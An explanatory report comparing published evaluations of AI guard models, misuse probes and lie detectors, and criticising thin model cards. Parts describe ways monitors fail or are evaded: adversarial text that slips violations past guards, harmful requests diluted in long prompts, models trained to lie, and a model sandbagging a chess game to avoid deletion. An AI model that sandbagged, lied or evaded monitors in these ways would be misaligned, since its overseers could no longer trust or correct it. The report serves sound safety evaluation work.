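Developers of guard models usually publish a model card, and many also release the model for anyone to download, so outside researchers can check the card. Four of these open models come from well-known AI companies. Meta's Llama Guard 4 labels text and images as safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard labels text in nine languages using 23 categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about whether a text breaks a policy that the customer writes, instead of using fixed categories. Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August 2026, answers a yes-or-no question that the customer writes about a text or an image, such as whether it promotes violence.

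### What the four developers publish

None of the four model cards gives the guard's classification results for any individual harm category, or for any individual language other than English. (For gpt-oss-safeguard, a technical report serves as the card.) The cards differ a good deal in what else they contain.

| Guard | Separate classification results | Measures | Inputs named as weak or unsupported |
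|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | English text; seven other languages combined; single images; multiple images | Recall, false positive rate, F1 | Defamation, intellectual property, elections, large numbers of images, AI-generated images, images without text |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | One internal test and two public datasets | Exact-match accuracy, F1 | None |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | Five datasets | Not stated | None |
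| Shieldstral | 21 tests, grouped into prompts, answers, multilingual text, refusals and images | F1 | Encoded or transliterated text, very long documents |

Meta's figures are the most useful, because they include both recall and the false positive rate. These are the results from its card, of which NVIDIA hosts a copy:

| Input | Recall | False positive rate | Difference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
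| English text | 69% | 11% | 58 points | 61% |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 40 points | 51% |
| Single images | 41% | 9% | 32 points | 38% |
| Multiple images | 61% | 9% | 52 points | 52% |

Llama Guard 4 misses 31% of harmful answers in English and 57% in seven other languages. The 57% figure combines all seven, which include French, Hindi and Thai, so a reader can't tell whether the guard does much worse in some than in others. Each figure also averages over 13 categories of harm. Meta says Llama Guard 4 roughly matches or exceeds Llama Guard 3, but its recall in the seven languages is two percentage points lower. All of these figures come from labelling an AI system's answers, so they don't measure how well the guard filters users' prompts, its other advertised use.

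Meta does name specific weaknesses. The guard may need up-to-date facts to judge defamation, intellectual property and election claims, and Meta recommends more complex systems for customers who are highly sensitive to these harms. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page, text that accompanies an image should be in English, and the guard does not support AI-generated images or images without text. The card's section on limits omits these restrictions, although customers can act on them.

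OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) has ten tables of results, but only two measure classification. The other eight measure how the models behave as chatbots, a use that OpenAI advises against. All the results broken down by language or hazard are in those eight. The multilingual table gives scores in 14 languages on MMMLU, a translated set of exam questions. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model's scores range from 85.3% in Spanish to 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI states that these scores do not directly assess classification. A customer with Yoruba-speaking users might suspect that the guard is weaker in Yoruba, but would have no figure for how much weaker.

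OpenAI's internal classification test gives the model several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the verdict is right under every one. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If errors are independent, 46% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or about 93% with ten. The report lists two limits: a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better, and the model is slow and expensive to run. Neither limit helps a customer work out which kinds of content the model shouldn't be used to classify.

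The page for NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) gives even less detail. It lists five scores between 66.97 and 95.36 without naming the metric or breaking them down by language or category. It lists no limitations, although it refers readers to separate documents on bias, explainability, safety and privacy.

Mistral's model card for Shieldstral, *Shieldstral 1.0*, does have a section on limits. Under "Uneven coverage", Mistral warns that reliability varies across languages and domains that are unevenly represented in the training data, but it doesn't name any of them. The card lists 12 supported languages, but each multilingual score is a single average. Mistral is well placed to be more specific, since it assembled the training data, about 54.1 million samples according to its technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026). To its credit, Mistral includes results on which Shieldstral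 loses. On prompts from RTP-LX, a multilingual test, Shieldstral's F1 is 70.3%, compared with 86.1% for a newer NVIDIA guard.

### What an F1 score can show

F1 depends on the share of harmful items in the test, so each score needs a baseline for comparison. One baseline is a filter that flags everything. Its recall is 1 and its precision is p, the share of harmful items, so its F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p).

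Shieldstral's highest F1 score is therefore weaker evidence that it works than one of its lower scores. Its F1 is 99.4% on prompts from HarmBench, which are all harmful, so flagging everything would score 100%. The result does show that the guard catches nearly 99% of these prompts, but a test without harmless prompts can't measure false positives, so it can't establish whether a guard is better than chance. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, Shieldstral's F1 is 84.1%. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, reports that about 7% of those messages are toxic. Flagging everything would score about 13% there, so 84.1% is much stronger evidence. Both Mistral and Artificial Analysis average F1 over several datasets, which combines scores with very different baselines.

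Meta doesn't state the share of harmful items in its test either, but recall, the false positive rate and F1 together imply roughly 10% to 16%. This is only an estimate, because Meta averages each measure over categories. At that share, flagging everything would give an F1 of about 20% to 30%, so the guard's 61% in English is better than it looks.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) shows how much F1 can depend on the base rate. It tests 14 open guards on 79,331 English prompts from four public datasets. Most of the prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text scored for toxicity from 0 to 1 by an automatic classifier. The researchers counted a text as harmful if its score was above 0.5, then repeated the analysis with other cut-offs. Changing the cut-off changes the labels, and therefore the base rate, but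 not the guards' verdicts. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. The third and fifth columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Cut-off for "harmful" | Share of items harmful | F1 from flagging everything | Qwen3Guard's F1 | Qwen3Guard's recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 79.3% | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
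| 0.5 | 54.7% | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 32.0% | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 24.4% | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

Qwen3Guard's F1 is highest at the two lowest cut-offs, but flagging everything would score higher there. At the highest cut-off, its F1 is much lower but beats flagging everything. Its recall minus its false positive rate also changes across the cut-offs, but by less than F1 does.

### Fourteen guards on one test

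Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider missing harmful content worse than blocking harmless content. Qwen3Guard comes first with 84% recall. They warn that some guards miss up to 75% of harmful items, referring to the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, though a hate-speech classifier called MetaHateBERT misses 84%. The false positive rates below are calculated from the paper's AUROC figures. For a detector that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, recall minus the false positive rate equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

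| Guard | Recall | False positive rate | Difference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 84% | 46% | 38 points | 0.756 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 77% | 31% | 46 points | 0.761 |
| PoliteGuard | 59% | 54% | 5 points | 0.578 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 11% | 22 points | 0.468 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 25% | 7% | 18 points | 0.380 |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0.707 |

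Eight of the 14 guards have a lower F1 than a classifier that flags everything would, though all 14 perform better than chance. PoliteGuard, which detects impolite text rather than harm, has a higher F1 than Llama Guard 4 but carries much less information. A classifier that flags everything would rank first on recall alone.

Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on one decision. It has a third label, "controversial", which the researchers counted as unsafe. When they counted it as safe instead, recall fell from 84% to 47%, which would put the guard tenth. The false positive rate fell as well, from 46% to about 7%, so recall minus the false positive rate was about 40 points instead of 38. The two settings separate harmful items from harmless ones about equally well and differ mainly in how readily they flag. (Mistral averages the two settings when it compares Qwen3Guard with Shieldstral, which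 gives a score that no customer would get.)

The test has a flaw similar to the one in the pooled RAGTruth scores. Harmful items come from all four datasets, but every harmless item comes from RealToxicityPrompts. A rule that flagged everything from the other three datasets would catch 27% of the harmful items with no false alarms, and would score further from chance than Llama Guard 4 or gpt-oss-safeguard. Within RealToxicityPrompts, where the comparison is fairer, Llama Guard 4 catches 22% of harmful texts and flags 11% of harmless ones.

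Harsh and colleagues also give recall for eight categories of harm. Llama Guard 4 catches 81% of violent content but only 12% of profanity, hardly more than the 11% of harmless items it flags. Profanity isn't among its 14 categories. A similar mismatch between a guard's categories and the test left an earlier Llama Guard with an F1 of zero on jailbreaks. But a mismatch can't explain why gpt-oss-safeguard flagged only 9% of profanity, because that model received a policy for each category.

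The labels may be part of the explanation. The toxicity score averages the scores of a prompt and the text that followed it, but the researchers tested the guards on prompts only, so some labels may reflect words the guards never received. The study is good evidence that these guards behave very differently from one another, but its recall figures may not apply to requests people type into a chatbot.

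The paper's false positive rates are also inconsistent. Its charts of right and wrong verdicts imply higher rates for most of the guards than its other figures do. For Llama Guard 4, the charts imply 27%, which would leave that guard only about 7 points above chance. The precision, accuracy and AUROC figures all imply 11%, so the charts are probably wrong.

### Results by domain

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, later renamed GuardSet-X, that has harmless counterparts to its harmful items in every domain. The researchers extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents, which cover eight domains and include platform rules, guidance for lawyers and the EU's AI Act. Language models wrote texts that break each rule and similar texts that comply with it. About half the items are harmful, so a guard model that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.667.

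Under Instagram's rules, the 19 guards tested had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. The first score is only slightly better than a guard would get by flagging everything. The second is clearly bad, but F1 doesn't show what kind of failure it is. In a balanced test, F1 equals 2 × recall ÷ (1 + recall + false positive rate). A guard with an F1 of 0.273 could be catching 16% of violations with no false alarms, in which case a lower threshold might fix it. It could also be flagging 19% of all items at random, and then changing the threshold wouldn't help.

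The same formula shows that one guard in the study, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, was close to chance throughout. Its F1 is between 0.46 and 0.52 in all 12 sets of results, which cover the eight domains and some subdivisions. Its recall on messaging platforms is 44.1%, which implies a false positive rate of about 44.8%, and the two rates are within about four points of each other in all 12 sets. These estimates assume that the published scores pool all items in a domain, and they are less exact if the scores are averages over categories. The fault may lie in the model or in how the researchers ran it.

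Kang and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.485 for this small model and 0.423 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and take this as evidence that smaller guards can be better. But both scores are below the 0.5 that tossing a coin would get. The larger model flags far fewer items in several domains, which lowers its F1, but in cybersecurity it catches 70% of violations with a false positive rate of about 1%. Kang and colleagues also measured false positive rates, but their main table includes only F1 and recall.

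Llama Guard 4's recall varies widely by domain. It catches 76% of cybersecurity violations, 23% of violations in education and 4% of those based on the EU's AI Act. The Act covers practices such as subliminal manipulation that fall outside the guard's 13 categories, so average recall over those categories doesn't measure how well it detects them.

A new version can also get worse in a particular category. Average F1 under Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for the fourth, but F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and fourth versions. Meta's model card compares those two versions only on averages across all categories.

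Meta and Mistral both warn that adversarial inputs can defeat their guards or make them less reliable, but neither gives figures. Kang and colleagues took violations that five of the strongest guards had all caught and added text meant to get them past the guards. WildGuard then let through 20% of them, and a version of IBM's Granite Guardian let through 93%. The same warning would fit either guard, though a customer would want to treat the two very differently.

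The benchmark is limited because language models wrote its examples. Its policies also come mostly from Western institutions and global platforms, so it doesn't measure how well the guards would perform under other countries' rules.

### Prompts, reasoning and answers

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a guard may have to check that reasoning too. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and final answers. The average F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 66.3% on reasoning and 70.5% on answers, and the researchers conclude that reasoning is the hardest to judge.

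The base rates account for much of this pattern. About 57% of the prompts are unsafe, compared with 46% of the reasoning and 45% of the answers. A classifier that flagged everything would score 0.73 on prompts, 0.63 on reasoning and 0.62 on answers, so the observed drop from prompts to reasoning is about as large as the drop in this baseline. The prompts may also be easier to classify for a reason unrelated to safety, because the researchers took the safe and unsafe prompts from different datasets. The comparison between reasoning and answers is sounder, since their base rates are almost the same.

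Wu and colleagues' error rates for individual guards are easier to interpret. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B misses 13.7% of unsafe reasoning and wrongly flags 15.8% of safe reasoning. For answers, it misses 10.6% of unsafe ones and wrongly flags 14.8% of safe ones. The best-balanced guard on prompts, PolyGuard-8B, misses 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 9.1% of safe ones.

This test includes three of the guards whose model cards are discussed above. Wu and colleagues found that all three miss unsafe content considerably more often than they flag safe content.

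| Guard | F1 on prompts | F1 on reasoning | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 0.870 | 0.796 | 0.814 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 0.860 | 0.777 | 0.808 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.665 | 0.507 | 0.629 |
| Flagging everything | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Llama Guard 4 does much worse at screening reasoning than at screening answers, and Meta's model card has no figure for reasoning.

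### Policies that customers write

Developers can reasonably object to demands for results in every domain. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single set of categories is correct, because the same content can be fine on a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. If customers write the policy, developers can't list results in a model card for every policy customers might write. Meta similarly declines to compare Llama Guard 4 with competitors because their policies differ from its own.

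The outside tests support this up to a point. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25% of harmful items in Harsh and colleagues' test, but its F1 of 0.87 on Wu and colleagues' prompts implies a recall of at least 77%. The two tests used different texts and different policies, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap. Still, a single recall figure for this model would clearly have misled some readers.

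However, the reply doesn't cover most of what is missing from the cards. Language, text length, image type and whether the model is checking a prompt or an answer don't depend on the policy, so a developer can hold one policy fixed, vary these, and publish the results. OpenAI could also publish more of what it has already measured. To know whether all the model's verdicts were right, it must have compared each policy's verdict with the correct one.

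A developer can also test how well a guard follows unfamiliar policies. For Shieldstral, Mistral designed 52 narrow categories of harm separately from those in the training data, and had language models write pairs of similar texts. In one pair, the guard is asked whether each text describes deliberate physical harm. One text does, and the other describes a kidnapping. Both are harmful, so a guard that ignored the question and flagged anything harmful would do no better than chance. *Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 91.3%, which is good evidence that the model uses the question, at least on machine-written examples, but the model card omits this result. A breakdown by category would give customers some idea of which kinds of policy the model handles worst.

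The reply also shifts testing onto customers, who may not have labelled examples of their own. Artificial Analysis says that in high-stakes uses such as child safety, recall on the harms specific to a customer's domain matters more than aggregate F1, and that there is no common standard for evaluating guards. Without one, a hospital or a school would have to build its own test to compare two products.

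### Limits in model cards generally

Model cards for AI models of all kinds normally have little on limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) surveyed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that 17% had a section on risks and limitations. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had one. Many of these sections are partly boilerplate, since about 89% of the completed limitations sections in the top 100 contained disclaimers.

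Newer counts found no improvement in how model cards document risks. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 cards from July 2024 and found that 14% mentioned risks. It reports that 96% of those had copied the text from a set of 2,672 cards. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) appears to cover the same cards but describes them differently. It reports that about 85% of the 64,116 cards with a risk section had no substantive information in it, and that removing duplicates from the rest left 2,672. On either account, fewer than 1% of the 450,000 cards had risk information of their own.

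A smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), found a safety evaluation in about 65% of 100 model cards, but rarely in any depth. Surveys that only count sections will overstate how much readers learn. For example, they would count Shieldstral's card as having a section on limits, although its warning about uneven coverage doesn't specify a language or domain.

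## Probes and lie detectors: limits that laboratories and researchers published

Model cards for guard models tend to mention weaknesses only in general terms. AI companies and other researchers have been much more specific about the weaknesses of probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They published these results in research papers and blog posts, so someone who reads only model cards will miss them.

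### How a misuse probe works and what it costs

A misuse probe works like the linear probes for hallucinations, except that developers train it on prompts that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless. It reads the hidden states from one layer, usually near the middle of the model. In the simplest design, the score of a prompt with n tokens is

score = (1/n) × Σ (w · xⱼ) + b

where xⱼ is the hidden state at token j, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training leaves the language model itself unchanged, and the developers choose a threshold using a separate set of labelled prompts.

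Probes need little extra computation because they use hidden states that the language model already computes to answer the user. A probe adds a few thousand multiplications per token, while a second language model would add billions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking all traffic with a model about as capable as the one answering could double a company's costs. The paper's best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models they were compared with, so a company can afford to run one on every request.

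### Google DeepMind's earlier negative result

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted negative results for sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's hidden states into more interpretable parts. In principle, a classifier built on those parts could detect harmful intent itself instead of incidental features of the training prompts. The team tested this on user prompts that differed from the training data. The autoencoders did worse than simpler linear probes, and the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

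Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods matched autoencoders on several tasks, such as spotting poor-quality datasets, though the researchers did not rule out other uses for autoencoders. By December 2025, the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards practical problems where it could measure progress, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

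The March 2025 post is useful to anyone choosing between the two methods. It also concluded that linear probes need little compute and perform very well, but this turned out to depend on prompt length.

### Gemini's probes and long prompts

Kramár and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because many harmless requests look similar, such as a developer's request to check code for security holes. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and on conversations with several turns, then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts of up to about a million tokens. The long attacks had a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code.

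| Test set | Linear probe | Attention probe | Redesigned probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks reworded by another model | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless items flagged** | | | | |
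| Short coding requests | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long coding requests | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short cybersecurity questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Conversations about cybersecurity | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

On long prompts, the linear probe caught 0.9% of attacks and flagged 0.5% of harmless requests, so at this threshold it was practically at chance. By the formula above, a 100-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt determines only about 1/9,000 of the average.

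The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still averages over the whole prompt. It caught 12% of the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues write that this design flags too much on long inputs, but in their results it flagged none of the harmless long prompts.

The redesigned probe computes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so the rest of the prompt can no longer dilute a harmful passage. It did not need long prompts in training. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked. This cut its misses to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

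Taking a maximum risks false positives, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a passage that looks harmful. One variant, which used the highest-scoring token for each of the probe's components, caught all the long attacks but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

Much of this is not visible in the paper's overall error figure, which is 6.2% for the linear probe, 3.5% for the attention probe and 2.6% for the redesigned one. A reader could not tell from the 3.5% that the attention probe misses seven out of eight long attacks. The figure is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting is sensible for a service where attacks are rare, but it makes the average a poor guide to what the probe misses.

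The redesigned probe still misses about a quarter of the conversations that turn malicious and over 40% of the reworded attacks. It also flags more harmless conversations about cybersecurity than the attention probe does, though the evidence for this is thin. The published percentages all fit a test set of just 61 such conversations. In that case, the redesigned probe would have flagged seven and the attention probe two, and the redesigned probe's true false-positive rate on these conversations could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%.

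Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when traffic is heavy. If one long prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the redesigned probe would flag about 97 of the 100 attacks in a million such prompts, but also some 12,300 harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using a probe as a first filter. When their probe passed the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving.

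A company that wants to build a probe can learn a great deal from this paper, which identifies the inputs that break each design, gives both error rates and includes the designs that failed. The paper is less informative for Gemini customers because, although its findings influenced the probes that Google put into production, it doesn't give error rates for those probes. The main results cover only cyber-attacks and only users' prompts, not the model's answers, and they aren't broken down by language.

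### Lies that a model was trained to tell

Researchers have also built probes to detect lies. Detecting lies is harder than detecting hallucinations from a model's internal activity, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. A model trained to say the sky is green might still believe it is blue, but it might instead have come to believe the claim or learned to produce the words as a reflex.

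Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a test of lie detectors, in November 2025. It covers models that follow an instruction to lie and models whose training made them lie. The detectors tested include probes and a method that infers lying from a model's answers to unrelated questions. Cooney, Africa and Irving report in *Did you lie?* (2026) that both performed near chance in many of the benchmark's settings. They also argue that such results are hard to interpret. In seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, they found limited evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

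Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, trained 13 models of their own, with better evidence of what each model believes. One group assumes that the user is a woman, or a man, and denies it when asked. The researchers checked that the assumption was real by setting tasks that depended on the user's gender but didn't mention it, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective changes with the speaker's gender. The version built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on its assumption in 78% of these tasks.

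They then compared three detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning. The Apollo probe, named after Apollo Research, averages a score over the answer's tokens. The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the hidden state as the model says yes or no. The unrelated-questions classifier asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the topic and uses the probabilities of the answers. The researchers report median balanced accuracy over the models. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that a detector does not flag, and it is 0.5 at chance.

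| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes have the same AUROC on trained-in lies, so they rank lies above honest answers about equally well. The Apollo probe's near-chance accuracy is therefore largely due to its threshold, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary answers. Resetting the threshold requires labelled examples of trained-in lies, which a deployer worried about hidden lies won't have.

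The detectors also seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues instructed a model, rather than training it, to hide its assumption about the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still near chance, but the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85. The first two therefore appear to fail on this kind of secret whether the model is instructed or trained to keep it, while the Did-You-Lie probe fails when the model is trained to keep it. This comparison covers only one family of secrets.

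A language model that read the written reasoning did best on trained-in lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That figure overstates its ability, because the researchers kept only examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues also corrected a result from Apollo Research's 2025 paper, which had reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. A deployer who trusted the original figure would have expected the probe to miss at most one lie in 25, when it actually missed more than one in four.

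Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes, but may help as one of several auditing tools. The detectors were better at catching instructed lies in more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The researchers don't know whether the same holds for lies that models were trained to tell, which they tested on only two closely related models. They also didn't train any model to evade the detectors, so the results may overstate how well the detectors would work on a model under pressure to evade them.

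### Results by kind of lie

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) published a negative result, broken down by type of lie, in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* on Anthropic's alignment blog. They elicited lies in 12 settings. In one, the system prompt told a model playing chess that a rating above 1,200 would lead to its deletion, and the model sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, by picking a worse move and then defending it. Other settings covered false statements of fact, agreement with a user's mistaken opinion, and false explanations of how the model had reached an answer.

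The researchers then trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to say whether they had lied. These detectors are not probes, because the training changes the model, but they also did poorly on unfamiliar data. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others, barely better than asking the model without this training. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help. Detectors trained on other lies found almost no sandbagging, and those trained on factual lies did not generalize to role-play.

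The detectors did transfer between two settings in which the model claimed to be unable to do something. Hopkins and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting, such as a denial of ability, rather than anything common to lies. A deployer would therefore learn more from testing a detector on their own kind of case than from a high score on "deception" in general.

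The labels limit how much any of these scores can mean. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with access to the correct answers, about a quarter changed. Some of the "lies" may not be lies. In one setting, a star next to an option led the model to choose it, and the model then gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. If the model has no access to the real cause of its choice, training can't teach it to report that cause. The study also didn't test deception in ordinary use, which deployers would most want to know about.

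EleutherAI, a non-profit research group which took part in Aletheia's Quest, found outright reversals. The lie-detection contest was held in July 2026 and modelled partly on Liars' Bench. The organisers supplied three baseline probes. The figures below are the probes' AUROC scores on the contest's two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, for three model families.

| Probe | Iris, Nemotron | Iris, Qwen | Iris, Gemma | Notus, Nemotron | Notus, Qwen | Notus, Gemma | Mean |
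|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 | 0.644 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.583 | 0.632 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.705 | 0.565 |

If each score comes from 400 transcripts, half of them lies, a probe at chance would usually score between 0.44 and 0.56. Most of the results on Notus fall in that range, as do all three for Nemotron on Iris. The Did-You-Lie probe's 0.338 for Gemma on Iris is well below that range, so the probe systematically rated Gemma's lies as more honest than its true statements. Reversing the probe's scores would improve this result but ruin its good result with Qwen. Even with Qwen, the probe was useless at the threshold it shipped with, where its balanced accuracy was exactly 0.500, the same as chance.

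After the contest, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on a wider collection of datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but gave significantly reversed results on at least one other. EleutherAI's own entry used a probe only when the conversation involved tools and a language model had found no factual claim to check.

That entry relied mostly on a small language model reading the conversation. The entry averaged 0.926 without access to the suspect model's internals and 0.945 with it. But a judge that reads text can score well for reasons unrelated to lying. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, which said the model didn't know the answer. The reply was a lie only for the first 60. Three judges scored 0.66 to 0.76 even though the replies were identical. Whether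 a judge could answer the question on its own was a better predictor of which replies were lies, at about 0.82.

So the judges were probably using their own knowledge as a stand-in for the suspect's. This works when the two models have similar knowledge, but deployers have reason to be wary of questions that the monitored model can answer and the judge can't. The contest tested that case only weakly, because its datasets mostly involved facts that a judge could check. EleutherAI also points out that an agent on a long task can mislead by leaving something out of its report, which gives a detector no false statement to find.

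### Tools that turn internal activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach, an Anthropic tool that translates a language model's hidden states into ordinary language. One copy of the model turns a hidden state into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the state accurately. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model's hidden states encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

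The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. The researchers report that the descriptions become more informative as training continues, and they checked their audit findings with other methods. Monitoring live traffic leaves less opportunity for such checks.

Demand for these tools is growing because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards near-term safety work. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that the loss of monitorability makes it more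 urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read internal activity.

Of these three tasks, evaluation matters most to a deployer, who would need to know which kinds of misbehaviour such a monitor misses and how often it raises false alarms. The Gemini paper reports this for its probes.

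## OpenAI's model card for its child-abuse image classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In its model card, OpenAI (2026) reports results by age, race and sex, and the classifier does much worse on images of Black children than on the rest. The Gemini results came from experimental probes, but these figures describe a product that companies can use now, and they appear where a customer would look for them.

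Companies look for abusive images in two ways. The older one is hash matching, in which software reduces an image to a fingerprint and compares it with those of images that experts have confirmed as abusive. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, says this works even after someone has resized or compressed the file. The fingerprints come from organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US non-profit that companies report such material to.

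Hash matching can't find an image that nobody has already confirmed as abusive. ROOST, an organisation that builds free safety software, points out in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that sextortion (blackmail over intimate images) and AI image generators keep producing new material. A classifier can score an image that is on no list. François and colleagues describe two ways to build one. Some developers train it on confirmed abusive images, as OpenAI did. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids illegal training data but misses an image if either part fails. Buyers usually can't find out which kind a supplier sells.

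### Why there was no public performance data

According to ROOST, no supplier had published a model card for a CSAM classifier before. One reason is that the market is tiny, with fewer than five commercial classifiers for new material by François and colleagues' count. Most platforms that disclose their outside tool name either Safer, from the child-safety organisation Thorn, or Google's Content Safety API. OpenAI was using Thorn's classifier in 2025. Developers of general AI models publish performance figures partly because customers can go elsewhere, but a platform that needs a CSAM classifier has few alternatives, and switching would be costly.

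The test data is also illegal to possess in most countries, and labeling it reliably takes experts. Outside researchers found many of the failures in hallucination detectors and guard models by downloading a dataset and rerunning the tool. Nobody can test a child-abuse image classifier that way without permission to handle the images, so the public depends on what suppliers disclose.

Finally, no supplier wanted to be the first to publish imperfect figures, because it would have no competitors' figures to compare them with and might attract criticism or lawsuits. François and colleagues argue that if every supplier reasons this way, none will ever publish. They also say the lack of technical information has halted a number of child-safety programmes in the EU. ROOST has tried to put some pressure on suppliers through Coop, its free software for reviewing flagged content. Coop displays a model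 card for every outside detector it connects to, with empty fields if the supplier has published nothing.

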